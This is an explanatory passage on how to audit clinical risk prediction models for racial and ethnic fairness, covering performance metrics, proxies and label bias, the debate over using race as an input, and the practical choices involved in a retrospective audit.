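# Auditing clinical prediction models for racial and ethnic fairness when race is not an input and subgroup events are few

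## What does a fairness audit of a clinical prediction model measure?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of a health outcome. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a patient has a disease now, and prognostic models estimate the chance that something will happen later. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) gives two prognostic examples: the ISARIC 4C model, which estimates the risk that a patient with acute COVID-19 will deteriorate, and PREDICT, which estimates five-year survival for women with early breast cancer. Each occurrence of the outcome a model predicts is called an event.

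A fairness audit checks whether a clinical prediction model works as well for one group of patients as for another. The groups here are based on race or ethnicity, which is the protected attribute, meaning a characteristic that should not cause anyone to fare worse. Patients of the same race or ethnicity form a subgroup. The auditor usually works retrospectively, using stored predictions and the outcomes that followed to compute the same performance measure for each subgroup. A disparity is the difference in that measure between two subgroups.

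### From a risk to an alert

Many models are logistic regressions. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to a constant, and converts the total, L, into a probability:

p = exp(L) / (1 + exp(L))

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) works through a model of this type for death within 30 days of a heart attack. Its eight inputs are age, sex, a history of high blood pressure, a previous heart attack, low blood pressure, a fast heart rate, a four-step grade of heart function, and the number of electrocardiogram leads with a particular abnormality. Race is not an input. For a 70-year-old woman with four abnormal leads and no other warning sign, the published weights give L = −2.93, a risk of about 5%. Low blood pressure would add 1.39 to L and raise her risk to about 18%.

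A predicted probability affects a patient's care only when someone ties an action to it, usually with a threshold. The model flags patients at or above the threshold as high risk, and nothing happens for those below it. With a threshold of 10%, the model would not flag the woman described above until her blood pressure fell.

Choosing a threshold requires a judgement about harms. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. A 10% threshold for advanced surgery means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each woman who needs one. Clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. Other models run continuously. A sepsis model, for example, recalculates the risk as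 new vital signs and laboratory values arrive, and an alert brings a nurse or doctor to the bedside.

### The measures

Once outcomes are known, each patient falls into one of four categories. True positives (TP) had the event and the model flagged them; false negatives (FN) had the event but the model did not flag them. False positives (FP) did not have the event, but the model flagged them, and true negatives (TN) are the remaining patients. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours. At the 10% threshold, they counted 414 true positives, 20 false negatives, 164 false positives and 296 true negatives. The table applies each measure to these women. In the formulas, y is 1 for a patient with the event and 0 for a patient without it, p is the predicted risk, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p).

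| Measure | Formula | Meaning | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of events that the model flagged | 414 / 434 = 95% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of patients without the event whom the model flagged | 164 / 460 = 36% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged patients who had the event | 414 / 578 = 72% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) | sum of y / sum of p | Events that occurred for each event predicted; ideal value 1 | 1.23 |
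| Calibration slope | b in: logit(probability of event) = a + b × logit(p) | Whether the predicted risks spread out too far (below 1) or too little (above 1) | 0.93 |
| AUROC | pairs with p(event) > p(no event) / all pairs of one patient with the event and one without | Chance that a random patient with the event has the higher predicted risk | 0.91 |

The first three metrics, sensitivity, the false positive rate and PPV, depend on the threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients who deteriorated that the model flagged, and the false positive rate is the share flagged among those who did not deteriorate. PPV is the share of alerts that were followed by deterioration. Low sensitivity affects families whose children deteriorate without an alert, and low PPV affects nurses who respond to repeated false alerts.

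The O:E ratio and the slope both describe calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and how often events occur. An auditor needs both, as the heart-attack model shows. When Riley and colleagues applied it to 38,642 new patients, the O:E ratio was 1.01, close to the ideal of 1, but the slope was 0.72. The model predicted about the right total number of deaths but overstated the risk of the patients it ranked highest. Both papers therefore recommend a calibration plot of observed frequency against predicted risk as the main evidence, with the summary numbers beside it.

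AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery. An audit that compared only AUROC could therefore pass a model that badly understated risk in one subgroup.

Sensitivity can also change substantially with no change in ranking. When the same researchers recalibrated ADNEX to correct its tendency to predict too few cancers, sensitivity at the 10% threshold rose from 95% to 98% and the false positive rate rose from 36% to 58%, while the AUROC stayed at 0.91. So sensitivity may be lower in one subgroup only because the model predicts risks that are too low there, even if it ranks patients by risk equally well in both subgroups. Underestimated risks are easier to correct than poor ranking.

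### Which measure to compare

Statisticians who write about prediction models tend not to favour sensitivity. Riley and colleagues regard it as less relevant than calibration and AUROC because it requires dividing a continuous risk into high and low. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 63 fairness metrics from 42 papers and reached a similar view. It recommends comparing AUROC between groups only alongside a calibration measure, and using gaps in sensitivity only with caution and alongside gaps in the false positive rate.

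By contrast, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, start from the decision based on the score. For a sepsis alert, they put the missed-case rate first, at a fixed rate of alarms, because a late alert can lead to a death and a false one mostly takes up time and attention. The statisticians' objection seems strongest where an analyst picks the threshold for convenience. Where a hospital has already fixed the threshold and clinicians see only the alert, sensitivity is the share of events they were warned about, and it is hard to see how an audit could omit it. Reporting the false positive rate as well helps show whether a subgroup's sensitivity is high merely because the model flags nearly everyone in it.

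Another candidate, net benefit, puts false positives and false negatives on one scale. For N patients and a threshold t, it equals TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t). At a 10% threshold, each false positive therefore offsets one-ninth of a true positive. Matos and colleagues think net benefit is especially relevant to clinical decisions, but they found only one fairness metric based on it.

Of the 63 metrics in their review, 15 do not use outcomes and instead compare, for example, the share of each subgroup that the model flags. These are useful when the auditor distrusts the recorded outcome. Otherwise they are awkward in medicine, because a model that made no mistakes would fail the test if a disease really is more common in one group.

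The choice matters because no model can, in general, satisfy all the main criteria at once. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a risk score can be calibrated within each group, and also give equal average scores to both groups' members with the event and to both groups' members without it, only if the groups have the same outcome rate or prediction is perfect. Their proof covers scoring rules that have no access to group membership. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives the arithmetic for alerts, where r is the outcome rate:

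false positive rate = r/(1 − r) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If a model has a positive predictive value of 20% and a sensitivity of 80% in two groups with outcome rates of 10% and 5%, its false positive rates must be 36% and 17%. An auditor who tests every fairness criterion will therefore nearly always find a violation. Neher and Wolfson (2026) conclude in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* that auditors should therefore choose the metric based on the model's intended clinical use.

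Equality may also not be the right target. Matos and colleagues prefer to ask whether the model performs at least acceptably for every group, and they note that a drop in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80 may have different clinical consequences from a drop from 0.70 to 0.60. In practice, few developers consider this question. Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, examined 45 influential papers on cardiovascular and COVID-19 models and found none that evaluated a fairness metric, although comparisons of AUROC between sexes or races were fairly common.

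### What the hospital knows about race

When a model doesn't use race, the hospital may or may not have race on file. Three situations are possible, and they require different audits.

In the first case, the hospital records race, but race is not a model input (a variable the model uses to make a prediction). The auditor can join the stored predictions to the race field. The heart-failure models in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) are one example. They use every variable from an established risk equation except race, which the researchers kept for adjusting the training data and for evaluation. The intensive-care mortality model in *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024) is another example.

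*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes the dispute over whether to use race as an input. Critics of using it fear that it presents a social category as biological and leads doctors to treat individuals according to group averages. Others fear that omitting it makes predictions less accurate, especially for minority patients. *When Personalization Harms* (2022) observes that measuring performance by racial group requires data on race whether or not the model uses them, so neither position is a reason to stop recording race. A hospital that also deletes race from its records can't directly check how removing it from the model affected each group.

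In the second situation, the hospital has race data for only some patients. The number of patients without it may be small. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) lacked race data for 28 of the 1,005 patients in its test of a children's intensive-care model. The number can also be hard to determine. Rountree and colleagues describe a cardiovascular study of over nine million patient records in which more than 85% of people either reported their ethnic origin as White or did not report it. That combined figure does not show how many people did not report it.

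In the third case, nobody recorded race. The auditor cannot compute any subgroup measure directly and has to either infer race from other information or accept a range of possible values.

Indirect evidence suggests that the first situation is the most common. *Predict, diagnose, and treat chronic kidney disease with machine learning* found race or ethnicity among the inputs in only 12 of 68 studies, and *Predictably unequal* cites earlier work that rarely found it in cardiovascular models, even where it was known to be predictive. Of the 45 papers that Rountree and colleagues collected, however, 21 had no race data, and 16 of the other 24 used race as an input. Those counts describe the datasets researchers used to build models, but a hospital auditing a model on its own patients may well have better records.

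A subgroup can have few events whether race data are complete, partly missing, or inferred for every patient. Complete data do not add events to a small subgroup. Missing data reduce its count, because an event in a patient of unknown race is not counted in any group. Inferring race for everyone does not add events either, and it makes the group each event belongs to uncertain.

### An invented example

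Suppose a hospital has race on file for every patient but runs an alert model that does not use it. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Over the audit period, the larger of two racial groups had 200 events, and the model flagged 160 of them in advance. The smaller group had 20 events, and the model flagged 13.

| | Events | Flagged | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
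| Large group | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Small group | 20 | 13 | 7 | 65% |

The model's sensitivity is 15 percentage points lower in the small group. If this difference persists, the model will miss 35% of events in the small group and 20% in everyone else, and most hospitals would want to act on that. But the small group's sensitivity is based on only 20 patients who had the event, so each one moves it by five points, and flagging three more of them would have closed the gap. Including thousands of patients without the event doesn't help because, as Roy and colleagues note, sensitivity is calculated only from patients who had it.

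## Can a model that never sees race still work worse for some racial groups?

A model that never sees race can still work worse for some racial groups. Leaving race out guarantees only that two patients whose other inputs match will get the same prediction, which can still be right for one and wrong for the other. Computer scientists call leaving out the sensitive variable "fairness through unawareness". In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus give the usual objection that most of the remaining data are biased too, so a developer may have to choose between discarding everything and keeping biased data.

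### Inputs that stand in for race

A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about an unrecorded or unused one. Neighbourhood, insurance type and past medical spending can be proxies for race in the United States because they differ on average between racial groups. Surname and address can predict race well enough that analysts use them to estimate it when it is unrecorded, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

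When a developer fits a model, each input gets the weight that best predicts the outcome in the training data. If race is left out but is related to both the outcome and neighbourhood, the weight on neighbourhood will include part of the weight that race would have had. Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues (2024) warn in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* that developers can unintentionally reconstruct race this way, particularly when they use machine learning with very many inputs.

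Proxies for race can improve a model's predictions. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of death in hospital whose predictions for Black patients improved after its developers added location, income, wealth, language and education. Presumably those variables carried information about real differences in risk. Proxies become harmful when the outcome in the training data is wrong for one group, because they then let the model reproduce the error.

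### A biased outcome

Label bias is error in the recorded outcome that differs between subgroups. In the best-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

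The researchers had scores, inputs and later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and it asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

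The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the figures stayed close at the top of the range. But the algorithm did not work equally well as a guide to health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

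The explanation is that equally ill patients do not always receive equal care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and mistrust in dealings with doctors. An accurate prediction of a Black patient's costs therefore underestimated that patient's needs. The algorithm could make that prediction without race because its inputs included the previous year's costs. An auditor who compared the scores only with later costs would have passed the algorithm.

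The larger of two estimates of how much this affected who got help comes from a simulation, though people often quote it without saying so. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That increase would be hard to match with a real model, because the swaps relied on illnesses recorded in the same year the algorithm was meant to predict.

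The smaller estimate comes from three models the researchers built. They trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. None used race as an input, and they differed only in the outcome they predicted.

| Outcome the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
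| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions that flared up | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The new model was better at identifying sick patients, which is arguably the purpose of a care programme, though it was worse at identifying expensive ones.

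Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with the same scores had been picked at random. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with race still excluded from the inputs.

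### Less accurate measurements and records

Errors in the inputs can also differ by race. One example, cited by Were and colleagues, is the pulse oximeter, a clip-on device that estimates blood oxygen through the skin and performs worse for Black patients than for White patients. If an oximeter reads too high for a Black patient whose oxygen is dangerously low, a deterioration model that uses the reading will underestimate the patient's risk, even if its weights would be right for a patient with an accurate reading.

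Medical histories can be unreliable in the same way. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examined family history of colorectal cancer. A record with no family history may mean that no relative had the disease, that the patient didn't know, or that nobody asked. Among 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, Black participants were more likely than White participants to say they did not know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%). They were also less likely to report an affected relative (5.9% against 8.4%), although they were slightly more likely to develop the cancer within ten years.

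After adjustment for age, reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for White participants and made no detectable difference for Black participants. A model without race can give family history only one weight. The fitted weight raised the odds by 26% for anyone who reported a family history, which was too little for White participants and too much for Black participants. The model also underestimated Black participants' risk overall.

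When Zink and colleagues added race to the model and let family history count differently in each group, the Black share of the half of participants ranked as higher risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. AUROC among Black participants, which measures only ranking, rose only from 0.608 to 0.611. Poor records are probably not the whole explanation, since Black participants who reported no family history still had 38% higher odds of cancer than White participants who reported none. Zink and colleagues attribute this to several factors, including unequal screening and access to care. However, the difference in the value of family history persisted when they controlled for education, income and insurance.

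### The same inputs, a different risk

Even when inputs and outcomes are measured perfectly, patients with identical inputs can have different risks in different racial groups. A logistic model without race uses the same constant and weights for everyone. If an unrecorded factor raises the risk in one group, the model has no term to add that extra risk for that group.

Ladin and colleagues illustrate this with data from more than a million American patients with prediabetes, or raised blood sugar that can lead to diabetes. Black patients were about 35% more likely than White patients to develop diabetes. A model that used ten variables but not race systematically underestimated Black patients' risk. If a health system offered a lifestyle programme to the quarter of patients at highest predicted risk, Black patients would make up 31% of those selected with this model and 51% with one that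 included race.

The relative sizes of the groups determine how the model's error is divided between them. In a hypothetical example, suppose that among patients with the same inputs, 10% of White patients and 13.5% of Black patients have the event. A race-free model must give all these patients the same predicted risk, and the best fit is their average event rate in the training data. If 90% of them are White, that average is 10.35%, which is nearly right for White patients but more than three percentage points too low for Black patients. If the two groups were the same size, the average would be 11.75%, and the prediction would be off by 1.75 points for each group.

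How well the model works for a group depends on that group's share of the training data, so collecting ten times as many patients in the same proportions would not help. Giving each group its own weights could help, but the developer would have to estimate them from that group's events alone, and a small group may have too few.

### Models built with and without race

The most direct way to measure the effect of omitting race is to build the same model with and without it. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* did this for 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer at Kaiser Permanente Southern California between 2008 and 2013. The models predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, so that doctors could decide how closely to follow each patient. One version omitted race, while another included it and let its effect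 vary with cancer stage. The researchers set the threshold for flagging patients at a 5% risk, which flagged roughly three-quarters of them, because they considered a missed recurrence far worse than an unnecessary test.

| Group | Patients | Recurrence within three years | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race | False positive rate without race | False positive rate with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
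| White | 2,249 | 9.5% | 96.9% | 92.1% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 554 | 13.8% | 91.7% | 93.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 937 | 13.0% | 88.0% | 90.8% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 490 | 12.5% | 90.0% | 98.4% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

The race-free model missed about 3% of recurrences in White patients and between 8% and 12% in the other groups. Adding race moved more minority patients above the threshold, which raised the model's sensitivity and false positive rates for them, while both fell for White patients. The largest gap in sensitivity between any two groups narrowed from 8.9 to 7.6 percentage points, but the largest gap in false positive rates widened from 5.6 to 17.8 points.

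The researchers conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures. Their best evidence is the calibration slope among Black patients, which was 1.51 without race (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.93) and 1.09 with it. The other improvements are less convincing. The gap in AUROC shrank mainly because AUROC for Black patients fell from 0.79 to 0.76, and it did not rise for any group. Net benefit rose for Hispanic and Asian patients but fell for White and Black patients. For Hispanic patients, treating everyone as high risk had a higher net benefit than using any of the models.

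Some of these figures also depend on very few patients. A recurrence rate of 12.5% among 490 people implies about 60 recurrences, so the rise in sensitivity from 90.0% to 98.4% in the Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander group comes from correctly predicting about five more recurrences.

The researchers also tried fitting a separate model for each group as a remedy. AUROC fell to 0.68 for both Hispanic and Asian patients, from 0.72 in the race-free model, and the researchers attribute the drop to the small samples.

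Adding race made much less difference in California's prisons. Deardorff, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Mortality Prediction Model for Incarcerated Adults*, followed 89,430 people, of whom 506 died of natural causes within two years. The model was meant to find people who might need palliative care or qualify for compassionate release. Its inputs included age, sex, mobility, hospital stays, chronic illnesses and whether the person lived in an infirmary bed. The model performed similarly with and without race and ethnicity, so the researchers left them out, partly because including them might reinforce harmful stereotypes.

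Death rates in the prisons differed by race, at about 1.1% for White people, 0.5% for Black people and 0.3% to 0.4% for Hispanic people. So if adding race to the model changed little, the other inputs had probably captured most of what race could contribute. Capturing this may be easier for a model that predicts death from any cause, which can use age and frailty, than for one that predicts whether a particular cancer will return.

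A model can perform about the same with and without race as an input and still perform differently across racial groups. At a 5% risk threshold, sensitivity was 51.1% for White people, 49.0% for Black people and 40.1% for Hispanic people. Deardorff and colleagues report that their fairness measures were generally within accepted ranges, which for sensitivity meant a difference of less than 10 percentage points. The 11-point gap between Hispanic and White people is just outside that range, although the confidence intervals overlap (31.6% to 48.7% and 43.4% to 58.7%, respectively). Adding race to the model would apparently not have closed the gap. An auditor would have to look for another cause, or get data on more deaths before concluding that the gap was real.

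### Race-free equations for heart disease

The PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association introduced in 2023 to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease, provide a much larger test. They are an alternative to the older Pooled Cohort Equations, which used race. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* describes PREVENT as part of a move away from race-based algorithms. In place of race, the new equations can include an index of neighbourhood deprivation based on zip code, which is itself a proxy. According to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*, the data behind PREVENT covered 3.2 million adults, of whom 13% were Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian. The Asian group therefore had nearly 100,000 people, but it would still have had little influence on a shared set of weights.

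Some results are encouraging. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared PREVENT with the older equations in 298,276 patients. Both ranked patients by risk about equally well, but the older equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, while PREVENT's calibration slopes were close to 1 in every group. In a smaller study of 1,998 Black and White adults, *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* found an AUROC for predicting cardiovascular death of 0.77 with PREVENT and 0.71 with the older equations, with overlapping confidence intervals. Neither comparison isolates the effect of dropping race, because PREVENT also uses newer data and includes kidney function.

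Other studies have found disparities, including *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, which covers more than 540,000 people. PREVENT ranked patients by risk about equally well in the White and Asian groups. But its mean calibration, ideally 1, was 0.84 for White patients and 1.18 for Asian patients, so it erred in opposite directions for the two groups. Calibration also varied widely among Asian subgroups, from 1.04 for Southeast Asian patients to 1.39 for Korean patients.

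*Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* proposes a partial explanation for why recent validations found that PREVENT underestimated risk in Black patients. Someone who dies of another cause can't later have a heart attack, so the equations lower predicted risk to account for such deaths. They group all other causes together, in the proportions found in the original data, where cancer dominated. The paper argues that this adjustment will make predicted cardiovascular risk too low in a population where overdose, suicide and injury account for more of these deaths, and that standard recalibration won't fix it. This is a hypothesis, but it shows how the same inputs can correspond to different risks for reasons unrelated to heart disease.

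At least one group of developers has gone back to using race, in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*. In that population, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. The developers estimate that removing race would lower the prediction for a typical Black patient by about three percentage points. The other inputs therefore seem to account for most, but not all, of the 15-point difference.

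### The dispute over using race

Supporters of including race argue that people with equal risk should get equal treatment. If Black patients with prediabetes are more likely to develop diabetes than White patients with the same test results, a race-free model puts lower-risk White patients ahead of higher-risk Black patients. Ladin and colleagues argue that such a model ignores the unmeasured causes of risk that are more common among Black people. They add that a model with race will generally be at least as accurate as one without it if the outcome is free of label bias. The colorectal study suggests that this also requires enough patients to estimate the extra terms.

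The same paper lists three harms of including race. Doing so makes a social category look biological, and it conflicts with the principle, deeply rooted in American law and culture, that nobody should be classified by race. It may also reduce patients' trust in their doctors, although the paper's authors know of no direct evidence for that.

Critics also worry that adjusting for race could move Black patients into a lower risk category and so reduce their access to screening, a concern that Zink and colleagues describe. In their data, the adjustment did the opposite, because Black participants had a higher risk of cancer. The direction of the change depends on whether the recorded outcome is more or less common in the group, and therefore on how accurate the records are. In the care-management algorithm, adding race could only have improved the prediction of spending, which was the wrong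 outcome to predict.

Fairness also depends on how the prediction is used. Ladin and colleagues distinguish decisions that a doctor and patient make together, such as whether to have a prostate biopsy, from decisions about who gets a scarce resource. In a shared decision, an estimate that is too high can hurt the patient as much as one that is too low, so accuracy comes first. When treatment is scarce, patients benefit from a high score whether or not it is accurate, and accuracy alone is not enough to decide what is fair. The panel of 14 experts behind the guidance declined to recommend removing race from every model. It would allow race where its effect is statistically robust, large enough to matter clinically, and independent of other information that a clinic can reliably collect. The panel also acknowledged that a race-free model may be preferable when better accuracy brings only modest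 clinical benefit.

Omitting race prevents a model from giving two patients different predictions solely because their recorded race differs. Disparities can still arise in other ways, and an auditor can only know their effect in a particular hospital by measuring the model's performance in each group. Ladin and colleagues recommend doing this for any new model. They regret that developers who recently removed race from established equations, including those for urinary tract infection in children and for kidney function, have not always shown how well the new versions are calibrated in each group.

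## How is a retrospective audit carried out when race is recorded but not used by the model?

A retrospective audit links the model's prediction for each past patient to the patient's outcome and recorded race. The result depends on which patients the auditor includes and how the auditor groups and compares them. It is best to write those decisions down before seeing any results by race, because it is otherwise easy to favour, even unintentionally, the choices that produce the smallest or largest gap.

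Users of the checklist in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) first define what the model predicts, how the hospital will use it and which groups it could disadvantage, and then look for existing evidence. When Wang and colleagues tried this on four common models of hospital readmission, they found no validation study that compared performance for Black and White patients, so a hospital that wants this comparison will usually have to make it itself.

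### Fixing the model and choosing the patients

The auditor first freezes the model at the version, weights and alert threshold that clinicians use. The threshold matters as much as the weights because a disparity found at one threshold may not exist at another. For example, Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, has an End-of-Life Index that estimates the risk of death within 12 months. Epic preset two thresholds for it, 15% with sensitivity in mind and 45% with positive predictive value in mind. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, audited the index at Stanford using the lower threshold in primary care and the higher one on hospital wards.

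Next, the auditor uses the model to score past patients whose data the developers did not use for training. Every model fits some chance patterns in its training data, so it performs better on that data than it will on other patients. Almost any local patients are suitable if the model was bought from a vendor, but if it was built in-house, the auditor needs patients from a later period or patients the developers set aside.

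Some of these patients will have no score. Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, tested algorithms that detect transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis, a cause of heart failure. They started with 4,800 patients, 240 of whom had the disease. After they excluded patients whose heart scans did not yield a usable prediction, 3,368 patients remained, including 176 with the disease. In the two hospital settings at Stanford, Lu and colleagues lost about a quarter of their outcome labels when they linked them to Epic's scores, and almost half when they linked them to another model's.

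Leaving out patients without a score is reasonable if the aim is to judge the scores themselves. But these patients do not get alerts, so if missing scores are more common in one racial group, leaving them out hides part of the disparity. Hourmozdi and colleagues also ran their analysis counting every missing prediction as negative, which lowered sensitivity. An audit can report both analyses.

### The race field is data too

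The auditor then links each score to the race field, usually through the patient's record number. The best entries are the ones patients chose themselves. Others are guesses by staff. Lu and colleagues warn that several studies, including one in a Stanford family medicine clinic, found poor agreement between the record and what patients say. Ahmed (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, reports that misclassification in American health databases is most common among Asian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Hispanic patients. Many of these groups are small, so a few errors can greatly affect their audit results.

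In the invented hospital from earlier, two wrong race entries could account for more than half of the disparity between the groups. The alert model flagged 13 of 20 events in the small group (65%) and 160 of 200 in the large group (80%), a 15-point disparity. If two of the seven patients it missed in the small group really belonged to the large group, the correct figures would be 13 of 18 (72%) and 160 of 202 (79%), a 7-point disparity. Errors can also hide a disparity, because mixing patients from two groups tends to make the groups look alike.

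A patient's race entries can also conflict, for example "White" at one visit and "Other" at the next, so the auditor needs a rule for choosing between them. American records tend to store race and Hispanic ethnicity in separate fields, and two Stanford studies combined these fields differently. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) classed anyone with Hispanic ethnicity as Hispanic and used the race field for everyone else. Lu and colleagues kept every combination of race and ethnicity, so Hispanic patients recorded as "White" and those recorded as "Other" formed separate groups. This revealed a disparity that a single Hispanic group might have obscured, but it also produced a group of only three patients.

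Patients whose race is unknown are not a random sample of all patients. Among the 129,633 patients in the 2019 study, the small number with unknown race had a higher death rate, perhaps because some arrived too ill to answer questions. Byrd (2023), in *Validation of a proprietary deterioration index model*, tested Epic's Deterioration Index, which hundreds of hospitals use to identify patients whose condition is worsening. Measures of bias were 19% worse for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity and 14% worse for American Indian or Alaska Native patients. Byrd also notes that the vendor does not report performance by race or ethnicity. An audit should at least report the unknown group separately and give its size, although other methods are needed to estimate how its members' races could affect the disparity.

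### Broad categories and the comparison group

Even accurate categories can be too broad. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) used records from a Boston emergency department where patients could choose either a broad category, such as Asian, or a more specific one, such as Chinese. The researchers sorted 418,000 visits into four broad groups and 26 specific ones, then tested models of three outcomes: admission to hospital, death or transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within three days.

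The researchers compared the variation between the broad groups with the variation among specific groups inside them, using four performance measures for each of the three outcomes. The variation inside the broad groups was larger in 9 of the 12 comparisons, and in some it was more than twice as large. An audit that used only the broad categories would have missed that Brazilian patients, whom the researchers counted as White, had worse predictions than White patients overall for all three outcomes.

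Part of the variation reflects differences in the groups' outcome rates, since three of the four measures varied with those rates. Small samples do not seem to explain the variation, because the result held when the researchers reduced the broad groups to the size of the specific ones.

However, finer categories leave fewer events in each group, even in a very large dataset. The data included 779 visits by Cuban patients, which would mean fewer than 50 deaths or transfers to intensive care at the overall rate of about 6%. A sensible compromise is to keep the finest categories that patients reported, publish the counts, and decide in advance which groups to merge for the main comparison.

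The auditor also has to choose what to compare each group with. One option is the largest group, which in American audits is usually non-Hispanic White patients. Lu and colleagues instead compared each group with the whole cohort, which avoids treating White patients as the standard. But the whole cohort includes the group being compared, so the gap looks smaller than it would against everyone else.

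### What counts as one observation

A patient can have several admissions, and a model can score each admission many times. In the Boston data, Puerto Rican patients averaged 3.3 visits each and Chinese patients 1.8. Counting visits gives more weight to people who come often, and it can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If a model misses the same unusual patient at five admissions, the auditor has five missed events but evidence about only one person. The 2019 Stanford study avoided this by picking one admission per patient at random, although that discards events that may be needed to assess a small group. An audit can also keep every admission and calculate uncertainty in a way that treats each patient's admissions as related.

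When a model updates its score throughout a hospital stay, the auditor can assess every score separately or count each stay once. Byrd did both for the Deterioration Index and found that performance differed. If the model is meant to warn a nurse before a patient deteriorates, it is natural to measure sensitivity per deterioration event and to count an event as flagged if an alert came early enough to be useful.

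### Choosing the measure

The fairness measure should reflect the harm the hospital most wants to avoid. Hourmozdi and colleagues calculated three fairness measures but prioritized the false negative rate, which is 100% minus sensitivity, because doctors already miss amyloidosis too often in Black Americans. Several of the Stanford clinicians cared most about positive predictive value, which measures how often they would agree with a flag.

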